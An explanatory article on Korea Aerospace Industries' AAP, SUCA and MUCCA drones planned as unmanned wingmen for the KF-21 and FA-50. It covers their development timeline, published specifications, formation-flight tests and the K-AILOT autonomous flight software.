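# Korea Aerospace Industries' Adaptable Aerial Platform and the unmanned wingmen planned for the KF-21

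## What the Adaptable Aerial Platform is and how the idea took shape, 2021 to 2023

The Adaptable Aerial Platform (AAP) is a small jet drone that Korea Aerospace Industries (KAI), the maker of South Korea's KF-21 fighter, is developing to fly ahead of crewed aircraft and scout, jam or draw fire for them. It is the smaller of two drones that KAI plans to fly in one formation, with a KF-21 crew directing both. The larger is an uncrewed combat aircraft that KAI first imagined at about the size of a light fighter. It is a "loyal wingman" in the usual sense, an uncrewed aircraft that accompanies a fighter and takes on its riskier tasks. Press reports have confused the two drones from the start, partly because KAI's own account of them kept changing.

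KAI has its plant at Sacheon, in southern South Korea. The state-run Export-Import Bank of Korea owns 26.41 percent of the company, and Hanwha, a private conglomerate that also supplies the KF-21's radar, owns 15.89 percent, according to *Debate grows over KAI privatization as Hanwha aims to expand stake* (Lee, 2026). *S. Korea Accepts First KF-21 Boramae Production Fighter Jet* (Manuel, 2026) calls KAI a state firm, which is only loosely true.

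The KF-21 Boramae ("young hawk") took about 25 years to go from announcement to delivery. President Kim Dae-jung announced a domestic fighter in March 2001, and development itself began in December 2015 (Satam, *First Production KF-21 Boramae Delivered to ROKAF*, 2026). The first prototype flew in July 2022. The Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA), the state's arms-buying agency, certified the aircraft as airworthy in June 2026 after five years of tests (The Korea Times, *Korea's KF-21 fighter jet passes gov't-led flight safety evaluation*, 2026). The air force received its first production aircraft, a two-seater, on 22 September 2026. Major Han Jae-seok signed for it and flew it from Sacheon to its first operational base at Yecheon (Jung, *1st mass-produced KF-21 delivered to Air Force*, 2026).

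KAI plans to deliver 40 aircraft by 2028, all built to the initial Block I standard, which can fight other aircraft but not attack ground targets. Another 80 aircraft, built to the Block II standard with added strike weapons, would bring the fleet to 120 by 2032. According to Manuel, Seoul expects to declare the fighter fully operational by late 2027.

The simplest reason to fly drones beside such a fighter is that a few people could then watch a wide area and strike many targets at once. The air force gave parliament its own version of this argument in October 2023, when an official quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Air Force to Add Stealth Fighters to Strengthen 'Kill Chain'* (2023) described one or two crewed fighters controlling four to eight unmanned ones. The air force's target date for such a system was 2040.

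Drones could also reduce the danger to crews. The Block I KF-21 carries its missiles externally, which makes it easier to detect on radar than the F-35, the American stealth fighter that South Korea also flies. A fighter that switches on its own radar also reveals its position to any receiver in range. TWZ's *South Korea's Loyal Wingman Air Combat Drone Unveiled* (2025) describes an alternative in which a drone flies ahead and transmits what its sensors find, while the KF-21 stays back with its radar off and fires long-range missiles at the targets the drone has located. Any aircraft the enemy shoots down would then probably be the drone. TWZ had in mind a stealthy aircraft with internal weapons, and its headline refers to a drone built by KAI's competitor Korean Air, not to the AAP. The argument about forward sensors also applies to a drone as small as the AAP, but the argument about weapons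 applies much less well.

### How a crew and its drones would work together

Manned-unmanned teaming (MUM-T) is the military term for crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying a mission together, with the crew assigning the tasks. Its simplest form is not new. In Afghanistan, an American Predator drone sent live video to an AC-130 gunship, whose crew used it to strike (Yang, *One Year Since KF-21's First Flight... What About the 6th Generation Fighter?*). KAI officials described a similar role to Parakala (2023) of the defence publisher Janes, saying drones would serve as "sensor amplifiers" for crewed aircraft, vehicles and ships.

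In outline, a mission starts with an order from the KF-21, such as to search a valley, jam a radar or act as a decoy by imitating a fighter. The drone's software handles the flying, which includes choosing a route, keeping clear of other aircraft and adjusting when something changes. TurDef's *KAI Unveils MUM-T Concept for Air Combat* (2024) explains that remote control would not work because the drone has to keep pace with a jet and act on its own to avoid distracting the pilots. The drone carries out its task and sends back its sensor data. The crew compare this data with what they already know about the battle and decide what to do next, which may be to fire a missile, give a new order or retreat.

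This cycle can break down if the radio link delays or loses reports, or if the person giving the orders has too much to attend to. A fighter that has turned its own radar off depends on those reports arriving in time. Aviacionline reported that KAI was to lead a five-year project, from December 2023 to November 2028, to reduce the pilot's workload through voice control and software that recognises combat situations for the crew.

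The same concern explains why KAI keeps returning to the two-seat KF-21. In a single-seater, one person flies, fights and manages the drones. FlightGlobal (2023) reported that KAI wanted a second crew member, in the back seat, to command the AAPs. KAI originally designed the two-seater to train pilots for the single-seat version. According to Australian Defence Magazine, it proposed using the two-seater to control drones from the early 2030s, so the delivery of a two-seat aircraft in September 2026 does not mean the air force can already control drones from it. Shephard Media's *KAI develops MUM-T alongside fighter program* (2024) reported that a KAI official at the 2024 Singapore Airshow still put a twin-seat KF-21 at the core of the system. TWZ notes that China has built a two-seat J-20 stealth fighter, apparently for the same purpose.

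### From an unmanned FA-50 to two tiers of drones

KAI's first public idea was to use a jet it already built. In October 2021, to coincide with the Seoul defence show ADEX, the company released a computer-generated video of a KF-21 flying with three unmanned FA-50s, light combat jets related to its T-50 trainer. Jennings (2021), in *ADEX 2021*, saw cost as the attraction. The air force was acquiring more than 140 T-50s and FA-50s, and pilotless versions could add numbers to the KF-21 fleet at a comparatively low price. They could carry air-to-air and air-to-ground weapons, share their radar picture with the KF-21, act as decoys, or crash into a target. The air force had already been thinking along these lines. Aviacionline's *KAI will develop an unmanned FA-50 as the KF-21 Boramae Loyal Wingman* cites its vice chief of staff, Jeong Sang-hwa, as expecting the combined use of crewed and uncrewed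 aircraft to become essential.

An unmanned FA-50 costs less than a KF-21, but it is still a full combat jet and therefore expensive to lose as a decoy or a missile. KAI was still researching the idea in late 2023, according to Aviacionline, but the emphasis moved to new designs. In February 2023, at the Avalon air show in Australia, KAI vice president JaeHong Jake Kim described a concept that paired a two-seat jet with four unmanned aircraft, but said it was "not mature". AIDN's *Korea Aerospace shares big plans for KF-21 fighter jet* (2023) reports the remark. Work on a purpose-built loyal wingman began in May 2023. By July, Yang had reported a plan to finish a multipurpose drone by 2025 and then pair it with the FA-50, which would now serve as the crewed command jet instead of the drone.

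The two tiers appeared at the next ADEX, in October 2023. *ADEX 2023*, another Janes report (Kadidal, 2023), cites two members of KAI's KF-21 project team for the details. One KF-21 would lead four unmanned fighters, each with three or four AAPs of its own. That makes 12 to 16 AAPs, or 16 to 20 drones in total with the unmanned fighters, for each crewed aircraft.

Four unmanned fighters to one KF-21 fits the ratio the air force gave parliament that same month. KAI added the second layer. Project officials told Kadidal that the unmanned fighter would "also be an expensive platform", so they wanted something cheaper to fly ahead of it into the most dangerous areas.

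This reason is slightly awkward, because KAI had conceived the unmanned fighter as "attritable", meaning reusable but cheap enough that an air force can accept losing it in combat, and an aircraft that needs protection is not very attritable. The planned dimensions suggest how this came about. Kadidal's *KAI considers design options for loyal wingman* reports that at ADEX 2023 a KAI representative expected a length of 14 m and a wingspan of 10 m, roughly those of the FA-50. (Designers also spoke of a third of the KF-21's size, which cannot refer to length, since the KF-21 is only 17 m long.) KAI had set out to replace a converted FA-50 with a purpose-built drone and had arrived at a design about as big. By August 2024 KAI acknowledged that the programme's costs were rising, in part because its engineers were considering a high-performance turbofan engine, and said that the design might shrink.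 Rising costs for the unmanned fighter strengthen the case for using the AAP as a lower tier, provided that the AAP itself stays cheap.

KAI's picture of the formation, which The EurAsian Times' *Boramae's Bodyguard Drone Could Have Smaller UAVs Protecting It In Warzone* describes, showed three versions of the AAP around one unmanned fighter:

- a scout with a camera for visible light and infrared, to gather intelligence;
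- a decoy, to attract the enemy's attention and fire;
- a jammer, to disrupt the enemy's systems.

High-speed data links connected them all, and the unmanned fighter appeared to have an internal bay that could hold the three small drones. The officials who spoke to Kadidal listed attack as a fourth role.

Slides that KAI showed in Singapore a few months later give the clearest picture of how these would combine in a raid. Several ground-based air-defence systems with overlapping ranges protect a target. The AAPs enter first and use deception and electronic attack against the defences. The unmanned fighters follow and bomb the missile sites. The KF-21 comes in to hit the main target only when those threats are gone or much reduced. Asian Military Review's *Korea's Young Hawk is Growing Up*, which describes the slides, also answers a question raised in The EurAsian Times about whether the crew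 could still use the small drones after losing the unmanned fighter that leads them. KAI said that either the unmanned fighter or the KF-21 could control the AAPs. Control through the unmanned fighters greatly reduces the crew's workload, since the back-seater gives orders to four aircraft instead of twenty. After a loss, though, the back-seater could have to take over three or four more drones at the worst moment.

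The proposed number of drones has changed since 2023. In *LIMA 2025*, Kadidal (2025) reports four AAPs for each unmanned fighter, the top of the earlier range, and writes that an FA-50 could lead instead of a KF-21. At the Farnborough air show in July 2026, KAI presented one KF-21 with four unmanned fighters and eight small air-launched drones, according to Shephard Media's *FIA 2026* (2026). That is two small drones for each unmanned fighter and 12 drones in total, compared with 16 to 20 in 2023. The number of unmanned fighters has stayed at four since Kim's remark at Avalon.

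The government had not committed to any of this. DAPA's minister, Eom Dong-hwan, told Australian Defence Magazine that it was premature to say how successful the teaming work would be or when it would finish, though he was confident it would produce results. He wanted to pair drones with helicopters first, then with the FA-50, and with the KF-21 only once the technology had matured.

### One name, several aircraft

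KAI calls the small drone the Adaptable Aerial Platform (AAP) in English. Kadidal, FlightGlobal and Aviation Week's *South Korean CCAs Shape Up As KAI, Korean Air Share Design Details* (2024) all use this name, and none uses the variant "Adaptive Autonomous Platform". A number after the name is the maximum take-off weight in kilograms, so the AAP-150 weighs up to 150 kg. KAI calls the whole network of fighters, drones and data links the Next-generation Aerial Combat System (NACS).

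It is less clear what the name referred to in 2023, because reporters at the same ADEX described different aircraft. FlightGlobal called the AAP "effectively a loyal wingman" and likened it to the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a combat drone from Boeing's Australian subsidiary. Arthur (2023), in *South Korean manufacturers invest heavily in new UAV designs*, also called it a loyal wingman. Kadidal described it as an air-launched effect (ALE), a small drone that another aircraft releases in flight, and said a loyal wingman would command it.

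Kim gave a third version. He told Australian Defence Magazine that KAI would first develop a small ALE for the FA-50, then the AAP, which would be bigger and stay up longer, with at least four under a KF-21's control, and finally the unmanned fighter. The ALE and the AAP are separate aircraft in Kim's plan but the same aircraft in Kadidal's report. The Singapore slides match Kadidal's report on this point. In them, KAI starts with the AAP, with no small ALE before it, flies two AAPs under the control of an FA-50's back-seater between 2025 and 2027, and turns to the larger combat drone from 2028.

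These accounts conflict, and KAI may not have decided yet. The aircraft it later built supports the Janes description. According to figures KAI gave in 2025, the AAP is 3.1 m long, while Yang gives 11.7 m for the Australian drone, nearly four times as long. An aircraft as small as the AAP can accompany a loyal wingman but hardly replace one. The AAP is still sometimes classed as a loyal wingman, however. Aviation Week counted the AAP-150 among South Korea's collaborative combat aircraft, the American term for loyal wingmen.

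Sources disagree about when the AAP-150 first appeared. Kadidal (2025), in *ADEX 2025*, says that KAI unveiled it at the 2023 show, while Aviation Week says that KAI unveiled it at KADEX, an army exhibition, in 2024. KAI may have shown the concept at the first and the numbered design at the second. The term "air-launched" described an intention, since the AAP-150 that Aviation Week saw was to take off from a catapult on the ground.

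## The aircraft: from a scale model to a family of drones, 2024 to 2026

The AAP-150 that KAI showed at KADEX in 2024 was a modest design. According to Aviation Week, it would carry 24 kg, reach Mach 0.6 (about 735 km/h at sea level) and fly 400 km, or 200 km out if it has to return. Seoul is about 195 km from Pyongyang, so an AAP-150 that took off near Seoul could get there and back with almost no fuel left for searching or jamming. It could reach a target 400 km away only if the air force were willing to lose it, which is one reason its price matters.

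A drone launched from a catapult needs no runway, which is useful because runways are among the first things an enemy attacks. But it must burn its own fuel to reach the fight and leave well before the faster fighters it supports. Releasing it from another aircraft would solve both problems, but the AAP-150 at KADEX could not yet be launched that way.

### The first flights

In 2024, KAI was already flying a model of the AAP that Kadidal describes as about 20 percent smaller than the full-size aircraft. Aviation Week called it "20% scaled-down", which could be misread as one-fifth of full size. The full-size AAP is 3.1 m long with a wingspan of 2.2 m, so the model was probably about 2.5 m long. If KAI kept the same proportions and density, the model weighed roughly half as much as the full-size aircraft. KAI used it to check the basic aerodynamics and the response to remote control.

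In March 2025 KAI planned to try its AI pilot on the small version before installing the software on the full-size aircraft, which was due for delivery by the end of the year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KAI Validates Autonomous Flight with US Unmanned Combat Aircraft*. In May a KAI source told Kadidal that the full-size AAP would fly by September.

The full-size AAP seems to have first flown about a month late. Liu (刘, 2026), in *韩国无人机作战体系加速成形*, an article on the Chinese armed forces' news site, dates the first flight of the 150 kg AAP to October 2025. The smaller version had been flying since 2024, so the date only makes sense for the full-size one. If Liu's date is right, KAI flew a prototype in 2025, as it had told Aviation Week it would.

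ADEX opened on 17 October that year, and KAI's video there showed an AAP in flight. In *ADEX 2025 – Korean Aerospace Industries highlights its K-AI Pilot*, Valpolini (2025) describes a turbojet aircraft with a straight wing on top of the fuselage and a V-shaped tail, but does not give its size. If the full-size AAP first flew that month, some of the footage may well show the smaller version. FlightGlobal's *KAI tests autonomous aerial platform with AI pilot system* reports successful flights by the turbojet AAP with the AI pilot on board.

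A straight wing produces good lift at low speed, which suits an aircraft that leaves a catapult slowly. But its drag rises sooner than a swept wing's as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound, so it is a poor choice for keeping up with fighters. The turbojet is small and mechanically simple, but it burns a lot of fuel for the distance it covers.

### MUCCA, the larger drone

At ADEX 2025 KAI also named and defined the aircraft in the upper tier of its formation. The Medium Unmanned Collaborative Combat Aircraft (MUCCA) would weigh 5,420 kg at take-off, carry up to 545 kg and have a range of 500 to 600 nautical miles (about 930 to 1,110 km). Valpolini lists a turbojet engine with 4,100 lb of thrust. That is about a third of the aircraft's weight, enough for steady subsonic flight but not for hard manoeuvring against a fighter. The engine is more modest than the turbofan KAI had considered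 in 2024, which probably helped to contain the cost. According to Kadidal, the prototypes of Korean Air's competing aircraft have engines with 5,500 lb of thrust.

MUCCA's air intake is on top of the fuselage, which hides the front of the engine from ground radars. This is useful for an aircraft that has to attack air defences, but the fuselage can disturb the airflow into the engine when the nose points steeply upwards. An internal weapons bay reduces drag and radar reflections but takes up space that could hold fuel. MUCCA can also carry weapons on two pylons under each wing. Loaded pylons make it less stealthy, so they are most useful once the defences are weaker.

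KAI engineer Ryu Seongyeop told Kadidal that the nose could hold any of several sensors, including an infrared sensor that finds aircraft by their heat, a radar that steers its beam electronically, and an electro-optical targeting system. With the radar and air-to-air missiles, MUCCA would become an air-defence aircraft. Interchangeable sensors save the cost of putting every sensor in every drone, but ground crews have to choose before take-off. If the mission then changes, a MUCCA with the wrong sensor is not much use. A formation of four could carry a mixture of sensors.

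Ryu also said MUCCA would be more capable than Increment 1, the first group of American collaborative combat aircraft, built mainly for air combat. MUCCA would also strike ground targets. He was comparing a concept with aircraft that American companies have already flown, so his claim is best read as KAI's ambition.

KAI also showed a naval version on a model aircraft carrier with a ski jump, an upward ramp at the bow that helps aircraft take off from a short deck. Valpolini thought one of the drones on deck looked identical to MUCCA except for its arresting gear, the equipment that catches a cable on landing. Carrier landings are much rougher than runway landings, so a real naval MUCCA would need a stronger, heavier structure, leaving less weight for fuel and weapons. South Korea has no such ship, but Hanwha displayed a proposal for a carrier called Ghost Commander II at its own stand.

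### SUCA, the smaller drone

SUCA, the name of the small drone at the same show, stands for either "Small Unmanned Combat Aircraft" or "Small Unmanned Collaborative Aircraft", depending on the report. The drone weighs 220 kg, carries up to 20 kg and can reach targets 300 nautical miles (about 560 km) away. Its main advantage over the AAP-150 is that it fits in a tube, so a truck, a ship or another aircraft could carry and launch it. MUCCA could carry more than one.

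SUCA's swept wings are hinged under the fuselage and fold backwards so that it fits in the tube. Four short fins in a cross replace the AAP's V-shaped tail and are small enough not to need folding. Valpolini calls SUCA a close derivative of the AAP, but its wing and tail are new, and these largely determine how an aircraft flies. KAI can reuse the AI pilot and perhaps other equipment from the AAP. It will still have to show that SUCA can leave a tube, unfold its wings and fly away, which the AAP's flights do not test.

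| Aircraft | Take-off weight | Payload | Payload as share of weight | Range | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAP-150 | 150 kg | 24 kg | 16% | 400 km | Flying since October 2025, according to Liu |
| SUCA | 220 kg | up to 20 kg | 9% | about 560 km | Display model, no reported flight |
| MUCCA | 5,420 kg | up to 545 kg | 10% | about 930 to 1,110 km | Display model, no reported flight |
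| Naval MUCCA | not given | not given | not given | not given | Display model, no reported flight |

SUCA weighs 70 kg more than the AAP-150 but carries 4 kg less. Some of the extra weight is presumably fuel, since its range is about 40 percent longer. Some must come from the hinges and from a body that can withstand the launch.

### What the drones can carry

Twenty kilograms is less than half the weight of a standard 155 mm artillery shell, so SUCA will not drop bombs. Valpolini lists payloads for the same four roles KAI had planned for the AAP.

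Jamming is the best reason to build such a small aircraft. The jamming power that reaches an enemy radar falls with the square of the distance, so a jammer 10 km away is as effective as one a hundred times more powerful at 100 km. An air force would not send a crewed aircraft that close to a working missile site, but it might send a cheap drone. A decoy can also be light, because it only has to look like a larger aircraft on radar.

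The strike version of SUCA would carry a warhead of up to 20 kg, which could wreck a radar antenna or a launch vehicle but not a bridge or a bunker. It would destroy itself in the attack, which makes it hard to distinguish from a small cruise missile. GBP's *KAI presents advanced concepts for future air combat collaboration* describes SUCA as expendable and MUCCA as reusable.

With its 545 kg payload, a MUCCA could carry two 500 lb bombs (about 227 kg each) or two SUCAs, but not both. Two SUCAs weigh 440 kg even without their launch tubes, and a third would exceed the limit. This may be why KAI's formation of July 2026 had only two small drones for each larger one. The limit also complicates the raid in KAI's Singapore slides, where the unmanned fighters have to bomb the missile sites, because a MUCCA carrying two SUCAs would have only 105 kg left for its own weapons. KAI could divide the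 work among the four MUCCAs, or launch the SUCAs from the ground or a ship, but either way the formation would carry fewer bombs than the number of aircraft implies.

GBP gives MUCCA a much larger payload of 1,200 kg, which would be 22 percent of its weight. This is probably a unit error, because 545 kg is almost exactly 1,200 lb. GBP also gives a longer range than Valpolini, 1,400 km, and that difference has no such simple explanation. GBP's figures for SUCA (400 km, Mach 0.65 and 25 kg) are very close to those for the AAP-150, and Liu's top speed for the AAP, 790 km/h, is also about Mach 0.65 at sea level. GBP may therefore have printed the AAP-150's figures under SUCA's name.

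### Which drone for which fighter

That confusion would be understandable, since KAI itself soon used "SUCA" for both sizes. At Drone Show Korea in Busan in February 2026, KAI paired the FA-50 with the AAP-150 and the KF-21 with the AAP-220. The Asia Business Daily's *KAI Unveils Manned-Unmanned Teaming Systems at Drone Show Korea 2026* (2026) describes both drones as SUCAs under development. The AAP-220 is almost certainly the 220 kg SUCA from ADEX under another name. Korean Air also calls its KUS-FX design a SUCA, so the term refers to a class of aircraft, not a single product.

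The pairing fits the development schedule. The AAP-150 and the FA-50, a two-seat jet that KAI has sold abroad, are both already flying, while the newer KF-21 is paired with a drone that KAI has yet to fly. At the World Defense Show in Riyadh, also in 2026, KAI hung a one-tenth-scale FA-50 above and behind a group of AAP models. Army Recognition's *WDS 2026* (2026) interpreted the display as a pitch to air forces that want more combat aircraft than they can afford, with the FA-50 leading a group of drones instead of fighting alone. However, the FA-50 can fly faster than sound, a speed the AAP-150 cannot approach, so the jet would have to slow down or send its drones ahead.

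The air force's plans in November 2026 allowed for both pairings. Oh (오, 2026), in *공군 '로열 윙맨' 투트랙*, reports that the air force intends to buy foreign drones for its American-made F-35A, F-15K and KF-16 fighters, and South Korean ones for the FA-50 and the Block I KF-21. KAI has to compete with Korean Air to supply the South Korean drones.

KAI showed the larger designs only at exhibitions. In June 2026 it brought a model of the KF-21 with MUCCA and SUCA to a defence exhibition in Daejeon, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KAI Unveils AI-Based Manned-Unmanned Teaming Systems at Korea Defense Industry Development Exhibition* (2026). Song (송, 2026) writes in *KAI, 국방산업발전대전 참가…미래 전장 비전 제시* that KAI is still developing both drones itself. A month later, KAI displayed MUCCA surrounded by three AAPs at Farnborough, according to Shephard Media.

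### An FA-50 and an AAP fly together

In November 2026, Liu reported KAI's announcement that an FA-50 and an AAP had flown in formation for the first time. They flew 9 to 30 m apart for about 20 minutes, at an altitude of about 2,100 m and a speed of about 360 km/h. A photograph with the article shows the drone, painted red, beside the jet.

At its closest, the drone was about one FA-50 wingspan away. Flying a pilotless jet that near a crewed one takes precise control and confidence that it will not swerve. But 360 km/h is only about Mach 0.3 at that height, half the top speed that KAI gave for the AAP-150, and in combat the drone would fly many kilometres ahead of the fighter. The flight mainly tested whether the two aircraft could fly close together safely.

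It probably did not test whether the FA-50's crew could direct the drone, because Liu lists direct control by a pilot in the air as the next stage. KAI had planned a second formation flight for December 2026, and flights with four or more drones within three years after that. In 2024 it told Aviation Week that in 2027 it would demonstrate the technology for an FA-50 to control an AAP-150. That date still looks realistic for a single drone, since both aircraft exist and have now flown together. Liu's last stage is to move the technology to the two-seat KF-21. For that stage Liu names Korean Air's LOWUS as the drone, not MUCCA or the AAP-220.

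## The AI pilot: training, flight tests and planned autonomy, 2024 to 2026

A KF-21 crew managing 12 drones cannot fly each one itself, so KAI is developing an AI pilot for the drones. KAI officially named the software K-AILOT in March 2025, according to Chen in *KAI Signs Contract With Shield AI For Autonomous Flight Software*. The name is also spelled K-AI Pilot and KAiLOT.

K-AILOT has two jobs. The first is to fly one aircraft, which involves following waypoints (positions set in advance), steering around obstacles and threats, and recognising targets in sensor images. The second is to manage a group of drones. 최 (2026), in *[군대가 바뀐다③] 무인기 수백 대, 누가 지휘하나⋯'AI 지휘통제'가 전쟁의 판 바꾼다*, describes a future K-AILOT that analyses the battle as it develops and divides the work among the drones, so that the pilot of the crewed aircraft can concentrate on tactics. If the pilot asked for a search of a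 valley, for example, K-AILOT would assign some drones to search it and one to jam the nearest radar.

K-AILOT has flown a drone, but KAI has not yet shown it managing a group of them. KAI uses the same name for both jobs, which makes its progress easy to overestimate.

### Training without real combat data

KAI began researching AI flight control in the second half of 2023, according to Army Recognition's *South Korea's KAI partners with Shield AI to speed up AI development* (2025). Sungshin Lim, who runs KAI's AI development office, explained the main difficulty in The Asia Business Daily's *(14) Sungshin Lim, Head of AI Development at Korea Aerospace Industries*. Engineers design conventional aircraft software to meet fixed requirements and then check that it does. An AI model improves by learning from data, but KAI can obtain almost no footage of enemy weapons or real air battles.

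KAI uses synthetic (computer-generated) data. One supplier is GenGenAI, a Seoul company in which KAI owns a stake. A GenGenAI spokesperson says in *KAI collaborates with companies to develop AI pilot for UAVs* (Kadidal, 2025) that the company supplies artificial images and video that imitate the output of radar, visible-light and infrared cameras, lidar (which measures distance with lasers) and synthetic aperture radar (which builds a detailed picture of the ground as the aircraft moves).

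Synthetic data is useful because a computer can draw the same missile launcher from any angle, in snow or half hidden under a net, and can label every picture correctly since it placed the launcher there. But if real launchers differ from the drawings in some way nobody thought of, the AI will do well in simulation and badly over real terrain. This matters for K-AILOT because, according to Lim, some of the core features that KAI demonstrated at ADEX were trained on synthetic data instead of real data. KAI hopes to make the simulations more realistic with help from Naver, a South Korean internet company with experience of "world models", AI models that predict how a scene will change.

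Labelled pictures are good for teaching recognition but less useful for teaching tactics, since nobody can label the correct move at every moment of an air battle. The usual alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries moves in a simulator, is rewarded when they work and gradually comes to favour those moves. K-AILOT may well use it, but KAI has not confirmed this in its public accounts of the software. At ADEX 2025, Valpolini understood only that K-AILOT improves from mission to mission through "machine learning", a much broader term. Konan Technology, another company in which KAI holds a stake, advertises its own AI pilot that uses reinforcement learning in simulation, but does not present it as part of K-AILOT.

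A student-style competition provides better evidence for the method. *AI 조종사 시대 성큼…공군 경쟁력 높일 해법은* (한, 2026) reports the results of the AI Pilot Challenge, a national contest that Korea Aerospace University held in 2026. Of the 290 teams that applied, with 873 members in total, 84 reached the preliminary round and 16 reached the final, where their AI pilots fought each other in air combat. Some teams wrote rules by hand, some used reinforcement learning and some combined the two. Reinforcement learning did comparatively well. It suits a duel because one side wins, which makes the reward easy to define. Success is harder to define for a scouting drone, and scouting is closer to the AAP's purpose.

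South Korea's military research body, the Agency for Defense Development (ADD), may also be working on air-combat AI. Bizhankook's *KAI Accelerates Development of 'AI Pilots' Superior to Humans for 2035 Deployment* credits ADD with two programmes that train AI pilots in simulation. ACE (Air Combat Evolution) covers dogfights within visual range, and AIR (Artificial Intelligence Reinforcement) covers fights at longer distances. But DARPA, the American military's advanced research agency, has programmes with the same abbreviations and division of work. ADD may have borrowed the names, or the article may have confused the two agencies. FlightGlobal also reports that KAI began a project with a "local defence institute" in January 2024 to develop AI for crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The institute, which FlightGlobal does not name, could be ADD.

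### What the American software does

In March 2025 KAI signed a contract with the American company Shield AI and its South Korean distributor, Quantum Aero, to use Shield AI's Hivemind Enterprise software tools. Army Recognition describes three main parts. Hivemind Edge makes decisions on board a drone, Hivemind Design lets engineers build and test AI behaviour, and Hivemind Commander lets people plan missions and give orders. The package also includes a detailed simulator that can replay real and simulated missions.

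Hivemind could therefore serve as an AI pilot itself, and Shield AI has used it on aircraft including the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. FlightGlobal reports that KAI would use Hivemind for the narrower task of verifying the AI pilot it was developing itself, in the hope of speeding up the work. Engineers would presumably run K-AILOT through simulated missions and correct its mistakes before risking an aircraft. Shield AI (2025) also presented the partnership as a way to accelerate KAI's development of AI pilots.

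According to The Asia Business Daily, KAI also planned to use Hivemind in "integrated demonstration tests" on the scaled-down AAP, so it is unclear whether any of Shield AI's code flew on the drone. Even so, we can infer little about K-AILOT from Hivemind's record. In one simulation that Army Recognition describes, Shield AI's software coordinated three V-BAT drones to watch a 10 by 10 km area. KAI has reported nothing similar for its own software.

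The simulator belongs to an American company, which fits a little awkwardly with Lim's case for developing K-AILOT. Lim expects countries to restrict exports of their best AI models as the technology advances, and fears that South Korea would then need foreign approval to use the "brains" of its own weapons. If KAI lost access to the simulator, development would probably slow down, but drones already in service could keep flying, provided that K-AILOT contains no licensed code. Buying a complete American AI pilot would create a much greater dependence.

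### The 2025 flight tests

KAI set three tasks for the scaled-down AAP in March 2025: basic navigation, flight around obstacles and target recognition. It presented the results at ADEX that October.

Valpolini, who saw KAI's video of the flights and spoke to its representatives, gives the fullest account. K-AILOT flew the AAP through a series of waypoints, avoided obstacles without help and recognised targets. KAI's example of a target was a transporter-erector-launcher, a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile. South Korea has good reason to look for these, since North Korea's mobile launchers can leave a tunnel, fire and drive away. The representatives said that K-AILOT would eventually detect multiple launchers, so it was apparently detecting only one at this stage. KAI was adding obstacles with each round of tests.

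Most of these results probably came from the smaller AAP, since the full-size one seems to have only just begun flying. This makes little difference to the software, though K-AILOT would need adjusting for the heavier aircraft's handling.

FlightGlobal describes the tests as a demonstration of "threat avoidance and target engagement". Engagement normally means attacking a target, not just recognizing it, but neither FlightGlobal nor Valpolini mentions a weapon. The AAP most likely flew a simulated attack or an approach to a target.

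Valpolini's account includes no detection rate or count of false alarms, and the false alarms could matter more. Suppose a drone searches an area with one launcher and 5,000 ordinary lorries. If the software mistakes one lorry in a hundred for a launcher, it will report 50 false launchers along with the real one. A crew could not check them all in time, and sharing the search among eight drones would not reduce the number of false reports.

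The tests also involved only one aircraft at a time. KAI was still developing the teamwork, in which drones assign tasks among themselves and reassign them when the enemy shoots one down. KAI has not reported testing K-AILOT with a jammed data link, a live weapon, or a fighter crew giving it orders in flight. In November 2026 the drone flew in formation with a crewed FA-50, but the flight did not include a second drone.

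In August 2026, Lim said that after the flight demonstrations K-AILOT had reached level 4 to 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 that the US Air Force Research Laboratory proposed for the autonomy of uncrewed aircraft. In the original version of the scale, 0 is a remotely piloted aircraft and 10 is full autonomy. A level 4 aircraft adapts to faults and events by itself, while level 5 requires several aircraft to coordinate in real time. The flights that KAI had made public by then support a 4 better than a 5. Lim acknowledged that KAI still faced "significant hurdles" before it matched the world's leading companies.

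### Progress against the 2024 timetable

Bizhankook sets out the three stages of KAI's plan, apparently as they stood in 2024.

| Stage | Planned dates | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software logic and a first version of the AI | by 2026 | Met: K-AILOT flew the AAP in 2025 |
| Semi-autonomous formation flight, with automatic target identification and evasive manoeuvres | 2027 to 2029 | Not yet due, but KAI has tried target recognition and one formation flight separately |
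| Full autonomy, with unmanned combat aircraft performing missions on their own | 2030 to 2035 | Not yet due |

KAI is therefore on schedule, and slightly ahead in places, at least for the AAP. It also intended to install its AI pilot in the FA-50, but accounts of the timing differ. FlightGlobal reported in 2024, relying on the defence ministry's summary of a presentation by Lim, that the FA-50 would be exploring autonomous flight by 2026. Bizhankook places the FA-50 tests in the second stage, from 2027. KAI has reported K-AILOT flights only on the AAP, so the FA-50 work is either late or not yet due, depending on which account is right.

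Starting with the AAP makes sense, because in a crash KAI would lose only a small drone with nobody on board. But the FA-50 would allow tests that the AAP cannot, because it flies at fighter speeds and carries a real radar and weapons. A pilot in the cockpit could also take over if the software made a mistake. An AI pilot for an aircraft as large as MUCCA will eventually need that kind of experience.

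In May 2026 the defence ministry said that the KF-21 itself would eventually become a "sixth-generation combat system" by combining AI with manned-unmanned teaming (Kadidal, 2026, *South Korea outlines KF-21 roadmap for AI-enabled sixth-generation capabilities*).

### Flying on after the link fails

An enemy will try to jam the radio links between the fighter and its drones. A drone that depends on a distant computer to analyse its pictures becomes useless once those links are jammed, so K-AILOT has to run on a computer small enough to fit in the drone.

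In July 2026 South Korea's industry ministry chose KAI as preferred bidder for a five-year project to develop such hardware. Under the plan described by 류 (2026) in *국산 AI칩 단 무인기 나온다…KAI, ‘피지컬 AI’ 첫발*, a South Korean chip designer would lead development of the AI chip, and Samsung Electronics would manufacture it. KAI would build an autonomous control system around the chip and test both on its own fast, expendable drone. KAI intends to use the chip for K-AILOT later, so the 2025 flights must have relied on other hardware.

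A better chip solves only part of the problem, because a drone that has lost its link can keep flying and searching but cannot tell anyone what it has found. The other drones also no longer know which area it has covered, so they have to guess how to share tasks. This is probably one reason KAI also wants help with the links. On 22 October 2025 it announced a memorandum of understanding with the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), a research institute. The agreement covers mission autonomy, secure data links and integrated technology demonstrations, according to KAI's statement in Lee's *KAI partners with Dutch aerospace institute on developing AI combat systems*. GBP's *KAI and NLR to Jointly Develop Air Combat Systems* (2025) also reports the agreement, which the two organisations signed at ADEX. KAI's statement does not include a date or an aircraft for a demonstration.

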